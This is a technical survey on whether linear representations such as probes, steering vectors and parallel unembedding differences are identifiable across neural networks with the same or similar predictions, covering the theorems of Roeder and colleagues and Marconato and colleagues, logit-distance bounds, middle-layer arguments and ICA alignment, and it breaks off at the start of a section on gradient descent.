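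When an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates of every activation, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ transforms like the unembeddings and becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Steering vectors and probes are therefore different kinds of object, though both are lists of $d$ numbers. In the four-word example, the gender probe was (2, 0) and the steering vector was (2, −2), and their cosine of 0.71 did not mean that either was partly wrong. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, which the hypothesis does not specify.

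Which properties belong to a representation depends on which transformations count as mere changes of description, and Yao and colleagues rank the options by what they preserve. If any invertible linear map plus a shift counts, then only facts such as the dimension of a subspace or whether points lie on a line belong to the representation. Allowing only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling also preserves angles, and ruling out scaling preserves lengths as well. The architecture limits the choice. If it allows a change of weights that leaves the network's function intact, a claim about the function must remain true after that change. In a standard attention layer, for example, multiplying the "query" vectors by any invertible matrix and the "key" vectors by its inverse transpose does not affect the output. It can change the ordinary cosines between queries, so those cosines describe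 the weights rather than the function. At the last layer, weight changes that preserve the function can alter ordinary cosines but not the causal inner product.

The requirement also applies to the methods used to find features. A sparse autoencoder minimises squared distance, and only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve all distances. If two networks make identical predictions but their representations are related by some other invertible matrix, the same autoencoder can therefore have a different objective on each network.

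## Which linear properties must models with the same predictions share?

Multiplying every embedding in a network by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the unembeddings to match, can change the angles between embeddings but not the network's predictions. Two networks with the same predictions might also differ in nonlinear ways, for instance if a straight row of embeddings in one forms an arc in the other. A linear probe that works on one network might then fail on the other. Roeder and colleagues (2020) proved that, under a condition they call diversity, the embeddings of two networks with the same predictions can differ only by an invertible matrix. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, removed this condition and asked which linear properties all models with the same predictions must still share.

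### The theorem and its proof

Take two models of the same dimension $d$, with embeddings $f$ and $\tilde f$ and unembeddings $g$ and $\tilde g$, that give every next token the same probability in every context. Pick any token $y_0$ as a reference and write $g_0(y)=g(y)-g(y_0)$. A model satisfies the diversity condition if its embeddings span all $d$ dimensions and the differences $g_0(y)$ also span all $d$ dimensions. If one of the two models satisfies it, there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that, for every context $x$ and token $y$,

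$$f(x)=A\tilde f(x),\qquad g_0(y)=A^{-\top}\tilde g_0(y).$$

The proof starts from the log-odds of $y$ against $y_0$. The softmax denominators cancel, so the log-odds are $f(x)^\top g_0(y)$, and equal probabilities imply

$$f(x)^\top g_0(y)=\tilde f(x)^\top\tilde g_0(y).$$

Suppose the model $(f,g)$ is the diverse one. We can then choose $d$ tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, and put them into the columns of a matrix $G$, with the other model's vectors for the same tokens in $\tilde G$. The equation becomes $G^\top f(x)=\tilde G^\top\tilde f(x)$. Since $G$ is invertible,

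$$f(x)=G^{-\top}\tilde G^\top\tilde f(x)=A\tilde f(x).$$

The matrix $A$ does not depend on $x$, so it relates all the embeddings. To show that $A$ is invertible, choose $d$ contexts with linearly independent embeddings and make these the columns of a matrix $F$. Then $F=A\tilde F$, where the columns of $\tilde F$ are the other model's embeddings of the same contexts. Since $F$ is invertible and both factors are square, $A$ is invertible too. Substituting $f=A\tilde f$ into the log-odds equation for the same $d$ contexts gives the relation between the unembeddings.

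The original theorem required both models to satisfy the diversity condition. The proof above follows Marconato and colleagues, who require it of only one model, as does *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026). Roeder and colleagues also claimed that the unembeddings themselves are linearly related, which is slightly too strong. Adding the same vector to every unembedding never changes a probability, so predictions can determine only the differences between unembeddings. For example, in one dimension, two tokens with unembeddings 0 and 1 get the same probabilities as two tokens with unembeddings 1 and 2, but no linear map turns 0 into 1.

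The diversity condition requires at least $d+1$ tokens, and LLaMA-2 has nearly eight times that many. Roeder and colleagues call the condition mild because random initial weights almost never produce linearly dependent difference vectors. But an image classifier with ten classes and a 64-dimensional representation always fails it, because ten classes give at most nine linearly independent difference vectors.

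When the condition holds, the two models share every property that an invertible linear map preserves. A probe with weights $w$ on $f$ gives the same output for every text as a probe with weights $A^\top w$ on $\tilde f$. Parallel differences between unembeddings stay parallel, though angles and lengths may change.

As Nelson and colleagues explain the theorem, every training run with perfect optimisation on infinite data would give the same last-layer representation, up to an unknown linear transformation. The theorem does not cover the latent variables behind the text.

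### Experiments with trained networks

Real training is imperfect and finite, so Roeder and colleagues measured how closely trained networks match the theorem's prediction. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. An average correlation of 1 means one set is a linear transformation of the other.

The first experiment was a simulation that met all the assumptions. Two networks with different random initial weights learned to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, using labels from a network with the same architecture. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned the two representations almost exactly. A harder test used small photographs. Given a random patch from the top half of an image, networks had to pick out a patch from the bottom half of the same image among patches from other images.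 The correlation between separately trained networks rose during training. It was also higher with more data and with wider networks, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units.

Finally, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models in pairs. The two models in a pair correlated much more strongly at their last layers than at three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem but does not test it directly, because the four models have different dimensions and make different predictions.

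### Coordinates that have no effect on predictions

Models trained on similar text often have different dimensions, so a theorem that assumes equal dimensions excludes many interesting comparisons. Marconato and colleagues therefore dropped the assumptions of equal dimension and diversity.

A small model shows what can happen without diversity. Take the four words from the previous section and give each unembedding a third coordinate of 5:

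$$\text{king}=(0,0,5),\quad \text{queen}=(2,0,5),\quad \text{roi}=(1,1,5),\quad \text{reine}=(3,1,5).$$

The differences between these vectors all have a third coordinate of 0, so they span only a plane. For a context with embedding $(1,2,t)$, the third coordinate adds $5t$ to all four logits, and this shared term cancels in the softmax. The log-odds relative to "king" are therefore 2 for "queen", 3 for "roi" and 5 for "reine" for every value of $t$.

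Suppose that the third coordinate of the embedding is +1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, and that the other two coordinates carry no information about formality. A linear probe can read formality perfectly. Squaring the third coordinate of every embedding gives a second model with the same predictions, but the coordinate is now 1 for every text, so the embedding no longer carries information about formality. Two texts that differed only in formality now have the same embedding, so no invertible matrix can map the first model's embeddings to the second's. Deleting the third coordinate from all the vectors would also give a model with the same predictions, in two dimensions.

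To describe the general case, let $\mathcal F$ be the span of the embeddings and $\mathcal G$ the span of the unembedding differences. Projecting $\mathcal G$ onto $\mathcal F$ gives a subspace $\mathcal M$, and projecting $\mathcal F$ onto $\mathcal G$ gives a subspace $\mathcal N$. We can call these the effective subspaces, because only the parts of the vectors inside them affect the predictions:

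$$f(x)^\top g_0(y)=\big(P_{\mathcal M}f(x)\big)^\top P_{\mathcal N}\,g_0(y),$$

where $P$ stands for orthogonal projection onto a subspace. In the four-word model, both $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$ are the plane of the first two coordinates. They can also differ from each other. If all the embeddings lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and all the unembedding differences lie on its diagonal, then $\mathcal M$ is the axis and $\mathcal N$ is the diagonal. The two lines meet only at the origin, yet the dot products still vary from context to context. For this reason, one cannot simply use the intersection of $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$.

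The two effective subspaces always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the dimension of $\mathcal F$ minus the number of dimensions of $\mathcal F$ orthogonal to everything in $\mathcal G$. For the four words, this is 3 − 1 = 2. The effective complexity is also the rank of the table that lists the log-odds of every token against $y_0$, with one row per context and one column per token. Since this table depends only on the model's predictions, all models with the same predictions have the same effective complexity, whatever their nominal dimension.

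Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if their effective complexities are equal and there are matrices $A$ and $B$, invertible between the corresponding effective subspaces, such that

$$P_{\mathcal M}f(x)=A\,P_{\tilde{\mathcal M}}\tilde f(x),\qquad P_{\mathcal N}\,g_0(y)=B\,P_{\tilde{\mathcal N}}\,\tilde g_0(y),\qquad A^\top B=P_{\tilde{\mathcal M}}P_{\tilde{\mathcal N}} .$$

The condition on $A^\top B$ keeps the dot products equal, as the inverse transpose did before. By their Theorem 5, two models, whatever their dimensions, make the same predictions if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent.

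The equations imply equal predictions because they give both models the same log-odds, which determine the probabilities. For the converse, the proof again collects enough tokens to span $\mathcal G$, but it uses pseudo-inverses because the matrices may no longer be invertible. Comparing ranks then shows that $A$ maps $\tilde{\mathcal M}$ onto $\mathcal M$ without losing a dimension. If the dimensions are equal and diversity holds, the effective subspaces fill the whole space, and the result reduces to the linear theorem above.

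The "if" direction shows that models with the same predictions can differ outside the effective subspaces. In the four-word model, for example, they can differ in the third coordinate, so no proof could show that predictions fix it.

Theorem 5 does not apply directly to pairs of trained language models, because it requires identical predictions and a shared vocabulary. Two models trained on the same text would make identical predictions if both could represent the true distribution and reached the optimum. But some token sequences presumably never occur in real text, and a softmax cannot assign them a probability of exactly zero, so the models cannot represent that distribution exactly. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the theorem extends to the tokens that two vocabularies have in common, but they do not prove this. Nearly identical predictions are not automatically enough either, since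 *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) constructs models with very similar predictions and very different representations.

### Linear properties as questions about a text

To find out which linear properties equivalent models share, Marconato and colleagues needed definitions that use only text, embeddings and unembeddings. They divide a text into a context $s$, a query $q$ and a reply $y$. For example, the context "All roads lead to Rome" and the query "What is the written language?" have the reply "English". The string $sq$ is the context followed by the query.

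Their central property is relational linearity, an idea from work by Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001. Let $\Gamma$ be a subspace spanned by differences between the replies of interest. A model linearly represents the query $q$ on $\Gamma$ if there are a matrix $R_q$ and a vector $r_q$ such that, for every context $s$,

$$P_\Gamma f(sq)=P_\Gamma\big(R_q f(s)+r_q\big).$$

For the query "Is the text written in English?", $\Gamma$ can be the line through $u=g(\text{yes})-g(\text{no})$. Taking the dot product of both sides with $u$ gives

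$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes}\mid sq)}{p(\text{no}\mid sq)}=u^\top f(sq)=w^\top f(s)+b,\qquad w=R_q^\top u,\quad b=u^\top r_q .$$

The embedding of the text alone therefore determines, by a linear formula, what the model would reply if someone appended the question. In general, $\Gamma_q$ denotes the subspace of directions in $f(s)$ on which the replies depend, which here is the line through $w$.

The formula is already a linear probe. For a longer list of replies, their definition of probing requires the softmax of $Wf(s)+b$ to equal the model's own probabilities for those replies. An ordinary probe is trained on correct labels, but this one must reproduce any errors the model makes, such as mistaking Dutch for English.

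Their definition of a linear subspace connects a query to pairs of ordinary words. Suppose $w$ happens to equal the difference $g(\text{Rome})-g(\text{Roma})$. The log-odds of "Rome" over "Roma" directly after the text then equal, up to a constant, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" after the query. A model linearly represents a subspace relative to $q$ if every difference of two unembeddings in that subspace corresponds in this way to some direction $\gamma$ in the embedding of text plus query:

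$$\big(g(y_j)-g(y_i)\big)^\top f(s)=\gamma^\top\big(f(sq)-r_q\big)\quad\text{for every } s .$$

Steering requires a vector $v$ that changes the reply to one query without changing the replies to certain others. With yes–no queries, this means $w_0^\top v\neq0$ for the first query and $w_j^\top v=0$ for the others. For example, $v$ might change the answer to "Is the previous sentence written in English?" but not the answer about whether it contains a plus sign. Such a vector exists exactly when $w_0$ is not a weighted sum of the other $w_j$. The published condition refers to the union of the subspaces $\Gamma_{q_j}$, but it should refer to their span. Suppose the replies to two queries must not change, and one query depends on the first coordinate and the other on the second. Then no vector can steer a query that depends on the sum of the two coordinates, although the sum lies in neither subspace.

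This definition of steering is also more a formula than an intervention on the network. In a transformer, the last-layer embedding of $s$ affects only the next token. The network does not use it to compute the embedding of $sq$, so adding $v$ to it cannot change the reply to a later query $q$.

Parallelism is simpler. Two vectors are parallel in a subspace if their projections onto it are nonzero multiples of each other. Two unembedding differences, such as "easy"–"easiest" and "lucky"–"luckiest", are parallel in $\mathcal N$ if and only if there is a number $\beta\neq0$ such that

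$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid s)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid s)}=\beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid s)}\quad\text{for every context } s .$$

One could therefore check this kind of parallelism from the outputs alone. The equation also shows that exact parallelism is a demanding condition. After "The pawn reached the last rank and became a", a good model gives "queen" a much higher probability than "king", but nothing in the context makes "woman" more likely than "man" by a matching factor. Exact parallelism between those two pairs would therefore make the model's predictions worse.

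Relational linearity is just as strict, because it must hold for every possible context. A last-layer embedding only needs to contain what helps predict the next token, and an early plus sign usually doesn't help. The theorems of Marconato and colleagues do not cover hidden layers, but the evidence they cite for relational linearity, from Hernandez and colleagues (2024), comes from those layers.

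The property can also hold for uninteresting reasons. If a model always replies "42" when instructed to, with the same probabilities whatever text came before the instruction, it satisfies the definition with $R_q=0$. The definitions don't require the strings to mean anything, so differences between the unembeddings of four random strings could be parallel if the model's predictions had the right symmetry.

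### All or none

Suppose a model linearly represents a query $q$ on $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ lies inside $\mathcal N$ and $\Gamma_q$ lies inside $\mathcal M$. Theorem 14 in *All or None* states that every model with the same predictions then also represents $q$ linearly, on a corresponding subspace. The same holds for linear subspaces and probes, because they follow from relational linearity.

For the yes–no probe, the argument takes one line. If $w$ lies in $\mathcal M$, then

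$$w^\top f(s)=w^\top P_{\mathcal M}f(s)=w^\top A\,P_{\tilde{\mathcal M}}\tilde f(s)=(A^\top w)^\top\tilde f(s).$$

The log-odds of "yes" are the same in both models, so the second model has an equally exact probe with weights $A^\top w$ and the same constant $b$. The two models may have different dimensions.

The four-word model shows why $\Gamma_q$ has to lie inside $\mathcal M$. Suppose the vocabulary also contains the tokens "yes" and "no", again with a third coordinate of 5, and the log-odds of "yes" after "Is the text formal?" are twice the third coordinate of the text's embedding. The probe is then $w=(0,0,2)$, which is perpendicular to $\mathcal M$. Squaring the third coordinate of every embedding leaves all the replies unchanged, because they depend only on the first two coordinates of the embedding of text plus query. But the embedding of the text alone no longer determines whether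 the text is formal, so no probe on it can predict the reply. A linear property that one model has in an ineffective direction can therefore be missing from another model with the same predictions.

Under diversity, the effective subspaces fill the whole space, and the conditions hold automatically. The "none" half of the theorem then implies that if a diverse model has no exact linear probe for its replies to some query, retraining it with another random seed cannot produce one unless its predictions change.

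Parallelism is less robust. By Theorem 15, if two vectors in the span of the unembedding differences are parallel within $\mathcal N$, then the corresponding vectors of an equivalent model are parallel within $\tilde{\mathcal N}$. The theorem doesn't constrain their other components. For example, if every embedding has a third coordinate of 0 but the unembeddings vary in all three coordinates, the difference between the unembeddings of "queen" and "king" might be (2, 0, 0), and the difference between those of "reine" and "roi" might be (2, 0, 7). The two pairs have equal log-odds in every context, but the cosine between the difference vectors is only 0.27.

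### Why do plots show more parallelism than the theorem guarantees?

Marconato and colleagues pointed out evidence against a hypothesis they had considered, that researchers should see a linear property everywhere only if all equivalent models share it. Many studies reduce embeddings or unembeddings to two dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA) and find roughly parallel lines. PCA selects the directions in which the vectors vary most, whether or not these directions affect predictions, so large components that don't affect predictions would dominate the plot and hide the parallel lines. Since the lines are visible, these components must be small in the models that people train, though Theorem 5 doesn't require this.

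*All or None* offers two possible explanations. The chosen dimension may satisfy the diversity condition, in which case there are no ineffective components and parallelism holds in the full space. Or the training algorithm or the architecture may favour some of the equivalent models over others. The paper contains no experiments that could decide between these explanations.

Diversity alone is unlikely to be enough, because the parallelism in real models is only approximate, and an invertible matrix can destroy approximate parallelism even though it preserves exact parallelism. Suppose two differences between unembeddings are (2, 0, 0.01) and (2, 0, −0.01), whose cosine is almost exactly 1. Multiplying the third coordinate of every unembedding by 1,000 and dividing the third coordinate of every embedding by 1,000 leaves all predictions unchanged and keeps a diverse model diverse. But the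 two differences become (2, 0, 10) and (2, 0, −10), whose cosine is −0.92. Something in training must therefore bias networks away from such unevenly scaled representations, and the theory does not include that bias.

Correlating the two log-odds across many contexts gives a graded measure that must be the same for equivalent models, because it depends only on the predictions and the choice of contexts. The causal inner product from the previous section achieves something similar when diversity holds.

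These results explain why models with the same predictions share linear properties, but not why any model has such properties in the first place. The theorem is equally consistent with all of these models having a property and with none of them having it. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this, contrasting their question with that of Jiang and colleagues, who derive linearity from assumptions about how text arises. If, as in the equation for parallelism, parallel differences amount to log-odds that rise and fall together in every context, the explanation probably lies partly in regularities of human writing.

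## Do the guarantees hold for models that only nearly agree, and for middle layers?

Two training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities, so no real pair of models satisfies the linear theorem's main assumption. The theorem also covers only the last layer, while most probes and steering vectors come from middle layers. Its practical value therefore depends on whether models with similar predictions must have similar representations, and on whether anything constrains the earlier layers.

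### Close predictions, different geometry

The usual measure of disagreement between two distributions $p$ and $\tilde p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over contexts $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\tilde p(y\mid x)} .$$

This is the extra training loss of a model that predicts $\tilde p$ when $p$ generated the data. Nielsen and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* that this extra loss can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the two models' embeddings.

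A classifier with four labels shows how. Suppose the first model embeds every cat photo at (1, 0), dogs at (0, 1), cars at (−1, 0) and ships at (0, −1). The second model swaps the positions of dogs and cars. In both models, each label's unembedding points the same way as its photos but has length $\rho$. With $\rho=10$, a cat photo gets these logits:

| | cat | dog | car | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
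| First model | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Second model | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Both models give "cat" a probability of 0.9999, but the first makes "dog" 22,000 times as likely as "car", and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence is still only 0.0005, because it weights each disagreement by its probability. It would be 0.13 at $\rho=3$, and it tends to zero as $\rho$ grows, while the embeddings don't depend on $\rho$. Cats and cars have opposite embeddings in the first model and perpendicular ones in the second. A linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's.

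The published construction permutes clusters in the same way and works in any dimension $d$, provided there are at least $d+1$ labels. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001. So two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated geometries.

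A version of the same problem arises in language models, even though they rarely give one token nearly all the probability. Suppose only 20 tokens are plausible after some context. A small KL divergence then fixes the log-odds among those 20, which gives 19 linear equations for an embedding that may have 4,096 coordinates. The other equations involve tokens with almost no probability, so errors in them barely change the divergence.

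Nielsen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply similar representations, but weaker evidence about close distributions, because the KL divergence between the two models was large, at about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room to arrange ten classes consistently.

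### Distances that take unlikely tokens seriously

A guarantee needs a distance that counts disagreements about improbable labels. The one that Nielsen and colleagues propose compares log-probabilities after rescaling. Let $\sigma_y$ be the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-odds of $y$ against a reference label $y_0$. The main ingredient is

$$\operatorname{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\sigma_y}-\frac{\log \tilde p(y\mid x)}{\tilde\sigma_y}\right],$$

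computed for each label $y$, and for $y_0$ with the same scaling. The distance takes the largest of these values, together with the largest from a matching calculation that exchanges inputs and labels. Two further terms, with a tiny weight, compare the scales themselves.

If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the difference between the two models' rescaled log-odds has a standard deviation of at most $2\epsilon$, since each log-odds is a difference of two log-probabilities. Combining $d$ labels gives a bound of $2d\epsilon$ on a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which ranges from 0 to 1. The bound is informative only when $\epsilon<1/(2d)$, which for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 means a distance below 0.00012. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be informative even with only two dimensions.

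Smaller experiments suggest that representations become more similar well before the bound applies. The researchers trained networks with 20 random seeds to classify points in a plane by their angle, using hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and between 4 and 18 classes. Wider networks had distributions that were closer on average and representations that were more similar, and the results varied less from pair to pair. The researchers excluded networks with an accuracy of 90% or less. Most of these were narrow, so excluding them should, if anything, have made the narrow networks look more consistent. Roeder and colleagues had found the same effect of width in their image experiment.

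A 2026 follow-up by a slightly larger team, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure. Let $u(x)$ be the list of logits for a context, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance is

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb E_x\,\|u(x)-\tilde u(x)\|^2 .$$

In the four-label example, the distance is 4.2 at $\rho=3$ and 14.1 at $\rho=10$, so it grows while the KL divergence goes to zero. The average canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least $1-d_{\text{logit}}^2/(d\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the $d$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits. If a model's logits hardly vary in one of the $d$ directions, $\mu$ is small and the guarantee is weak.

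The KL divergence does limit the logit distance if every label always has a probability of at least some $\tau>0$ in both models:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL} .$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/32,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 14 million. A better proof couldn't reduce this factor much, because the dependence on $\tau$ is tight up to logarithmic terms.

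The logit distance also helps show which linear probes transfer from one model to another. Suppose a probe's weights are a linear combination of unembeddings, $w=\sum_y a_y\,g(y)$. Its output is then the same combination of logits, $\sum_y a_y u_y(x)$. Applying the coefficients $a_y$ to the second model's logits gives a linear probe on that model's embeddings, and the two outputs differ by at most $\|a\|\,\|u(x)-\tilde u(x)\|$. A probe for something that strongly affects the logits needs only small coefficients, so it transfers well. If the effect on the logits is weak, the coefficients must be large, and even a small difference in logits can make the transferred probe inaccurate.

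The follow-up tested this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher". The most telling data set consists of synthetic bird images with 33 species and 33 attribute values, such as the colour of the crest. Teachers learned both species and attributes, but students imitated only the species predictions. The researchers then trained linear probes for the attributes on ten-dimensional embeddings, with five teachers and five students for each:

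| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student minimising KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student minimising absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student minimising squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of 0.03, so the students that minimised KL divergence lost almost all the attribute information that probes could recover. They still identified the species slightly more accurately than their teachers did. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes of photographs and 50 dimensions, the correlation rose from 0.52 to about 0.77 with either logit objective.

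On the bird images, the students trained to match logits also ended up closer to their teachers in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. Some of the difference must therefore come from how easily each objective can be optimised, rather than from what the KL divergence fails to measure. Matching logits also has a drawback, because the student copies the teacher's errors about unlikely labels along with any useful structure. Nobody in this line of work has yet repeated the comparison on a language model.

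Ordinary language-model training minimises cross-entropy, so only the weak guarantee applies. The linear similarity that Roeder and colleagues observed between trained networks must therefore have some further cause. One possible cause, according to the follow-up, is the early phase of training.

### Why the last layer does not fix the middle ones

Lee and colleagues point out that the strongest experimental evidence for linear representations comes from the middle of the network. Probes and steering vectors for sentiment, for example, work best in middle layers and get worse towards the end. In a study of six behaviours, including hallucination and sycophancy, both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

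Let $r(x)$ be a middle-layer representation and $\phi$ the rest of the network up to the last layer, so that $f(x)=\phi(r(x))$. For any invertible function $k$, however nonlinear, a network with middle representation $k(r(x))$ and remainder $\phi\circ k^{-1}$ produces the same output. The shape of the middle representation therefore cannot be determined from predictions alone, and any guarantee about it needs an assumption that restricts what the remaining layers can compute.

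Nelson and colleagues restrict how much they may stretch or shrink distances. They call $\phi$ the decoder, and assume that for some small $L\ge0$ and any two nearby points $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|a-b\|\le\|\phi(a)-\phi(b)\|\le(1+L)\,\|a-b\| .$$

This is a local bi-Lipschitz condition. The decoder must also be smooth and never map two points to one, and the set of representations must be convex. If all optimal networks then have exactly the same output $\phi(r(x))$, their middle representations agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error for any input of at most

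$$\epsilon=c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two representations, and $c_D$ depends only on the number of dimensions $D$.

The proof takes two optimal networks and applies the first decoder forwards, then the second one backwards. The combined map $T=\tilde\phi^{-1}\circ\phi$ turns the first network's middle representation into the second's. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, so $T$ nearly preserves them. Alestalo and colleagues showed in 2001 that such a map lies close to one that preserves distances exactly, and exact distance-preserving maps are made up of rotations, reflections and shifts.

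The size of the bound is a serious problem. In three dimensions the constant $c_D$ is about 18.8, so $\epsilon$ is smaller than the diameter of the cloud of representations only if $L$ is below about 0.0014, which means the decoder may change distances by no more than 0.14%. Nelson and colleagues argue that weight decay, residual connections and other common techniques push networks towards preserving distances. But even if every local stretching factor lay between 0.9 and 1.1, their formulas would give $L=0.22$ and an error bound 13 times the diameter of the cloud.

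A small experiment shows the trend that the theorem predicts. The researchers trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits, with two-dimensional representations and layers that preserve distances except for an adjustable nonlinearity. As they weakened the nonlinearity, the mismatch between each pair's representations after the best rigid alignment fell towards zero, even though the networks reconstructed the digits less accurately. The gradual improvement is more informative than the match at the end, which was expected because a network of this kind with no nonlinearity can only do a form of principal component analysis.

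### From autoencoders to language models

Nelson and colleagues present the theorem as also covering the middle layers of language models. That step has a gap, because the theorem requires identical outputs and a language model's last layer is determined only up to an invertible linear map. If the "middle" layer is the last layer, the decoder does nothing, $L=0$, and the theorem would make last-layer embeddings unique up to a rigid motion. But an invertible matrix can change the cosines between these embeddings without changing any prediction. This kind of argument can at best support the weaker conclusion that middle layers agree approximately up to an invertible linear map.

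Attention causes another difficulty because the last-layer vector at one position depends on middle-layer vectors at all earlier positions. The decoder is therefore not a function of the single vector that a researcher usually probes. The theorem would apply only to the vectors at all positions, treated as one very large representation.

There is also evidence against the assumption. A map that nearly preserves distances between spaces of equal dimension is nearly linear, so a linear probe should work about as well after the map as before it. But probes become less accurate towards the last layer, which suggests that the later layers of real models discard or nonlinearly distort some of what the middle layers contain, at least for the properties those studies tested.

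### Removing the linear ambiguity with ICA

When two representations agree up to a linear map, whitening reduces the ambiguity to a rotation, and ICA then picks the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues prove that only the order and signs of the coordinates then remain undetermined, and that an initial mismatch of $\epsilon$ grows to at most $K\epsilon+K'\epsilon^2$, where the constants $K$ and $K'$ depend on the data and the ICA method. The coordinates need not be truly independent, but the best rotation must be clearly better than nearby rotations.

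They tested this on pairs of published models that differ in their training run. The pairs included two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, two of the image classifier ResNet-18, and masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. The average mismatch, as a fraction of the largest distance between two representations, was:

| Alignment | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 | Masked autoencoders (two pairs) |
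|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and sign flips only | 0.219 | 0.382 | 0.197, 0.218 |
| ICA, then reordering and sign flips | 0.202 | 0.312 | 0.145, 0.175 |
| Best rigid map | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.109, 0.104 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.036, 0.048 |

ICA is applied to each model separately, while the rigid and linear maps use matched examples from both. ICA achieved 59% of the best rigid map's improvement for the better pair of masked autoencoders, and 25% for Pythia.

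Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, which seems generous. Its error is about three times that of the masked autoencoders, and they do not report the error of the simplest baseline, always predicting the average vector. They also fitted and scored the maps on the same data. Most importantly here, the Pythia vectors came from the layer just before the output, so the experiment did not test a language model's middle layers.

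ICA's axes can still be useful in practice. Under stronger assumptions, including perfect reconstruction and independent, non-Gaussian latent variables, the ground-truth latent variables are also identifiable in theory. On four image data sets with known factors, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's score for keeping one factor per coordinate from 0.39 to 0.65, above the 0.59 of the best specialised method in the comparison. Another test used a model of microscope images to detect whether cells had been edited at the gene MTOR, in batches the classifier had not seen. The standard measure of accuracy (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.663 to 0.690 with whitening and to 0.705 with ICA, while a random rotation after whitening gave 0.679. The classifier splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so it benefits when the coordinates line up with real differences.

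### What a claim about a middle layer can rest on

Suppose a researcher finds a direction for truthfulness at layer 15 of a language model. Tests on that model can show whether the direction predicts truth and whether the model uses it, without any identifiability theorem. The claim that a retrained model would have a corresponding direction needs further support, which existing theorems don't provide because they require the later layers to preserve distances far more exactly than anyone has shown.

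An experiment could test whether a linear map relates the middle layers of two training runs. One could fit the map on some texts, check it on others, and see whether the first model's probe still works after the translation. The Pythia pair would be suitable. Success would justify treating the probe's direction as reproducible for those models and texts, but not the cosines between directions or the meaning of single coordinates. For sparse autoencoders trained on middle layers, the same uncertainty arises before the decomposition, since two training runs of the language model may not produce equivalent activations.

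## Do trained networks recover the concepts that generated their data?

The theorems so far compare one network with another, so at best they establish run-to-run identifiability. Asking whether a network has found the true concepts requires specifying those concepts and how they generate data. Three papers from 2024 and 2025 do this, each assuming a different data-generating process. All three conclude that the concepts appear linearly in the last layer, so they also offer explanations of why linear representations arise.

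### Words as combinations of concepts

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume that the values of a set of binary concepts determine each next token, and that every combination of values has its own token. The concepts may depend on one another. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next token is "king" or "queen".

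Write $\Delta_1=g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})$ and $\Delta_2=g(\text{woman})-g(\text{man})$. Why should these differences be parallel? The first answer resembles older explanations of word vectors. If gender is independent of the other concepts, the log-odds of female over male are the same number $k$ for both pairs, in every context $d$ that leaves gender open:

$$\Delta_1^\top f(d)=\Delta_2^\top f(d)=k .$$

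The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space that these embeddings span. But this explains little, because these contexts carry no information about gender. If both genders are equally common, $k=0$ and both projections are zero. A useful explanation must involve contexts that determine gender.

### How gradient descent aligns the vectors

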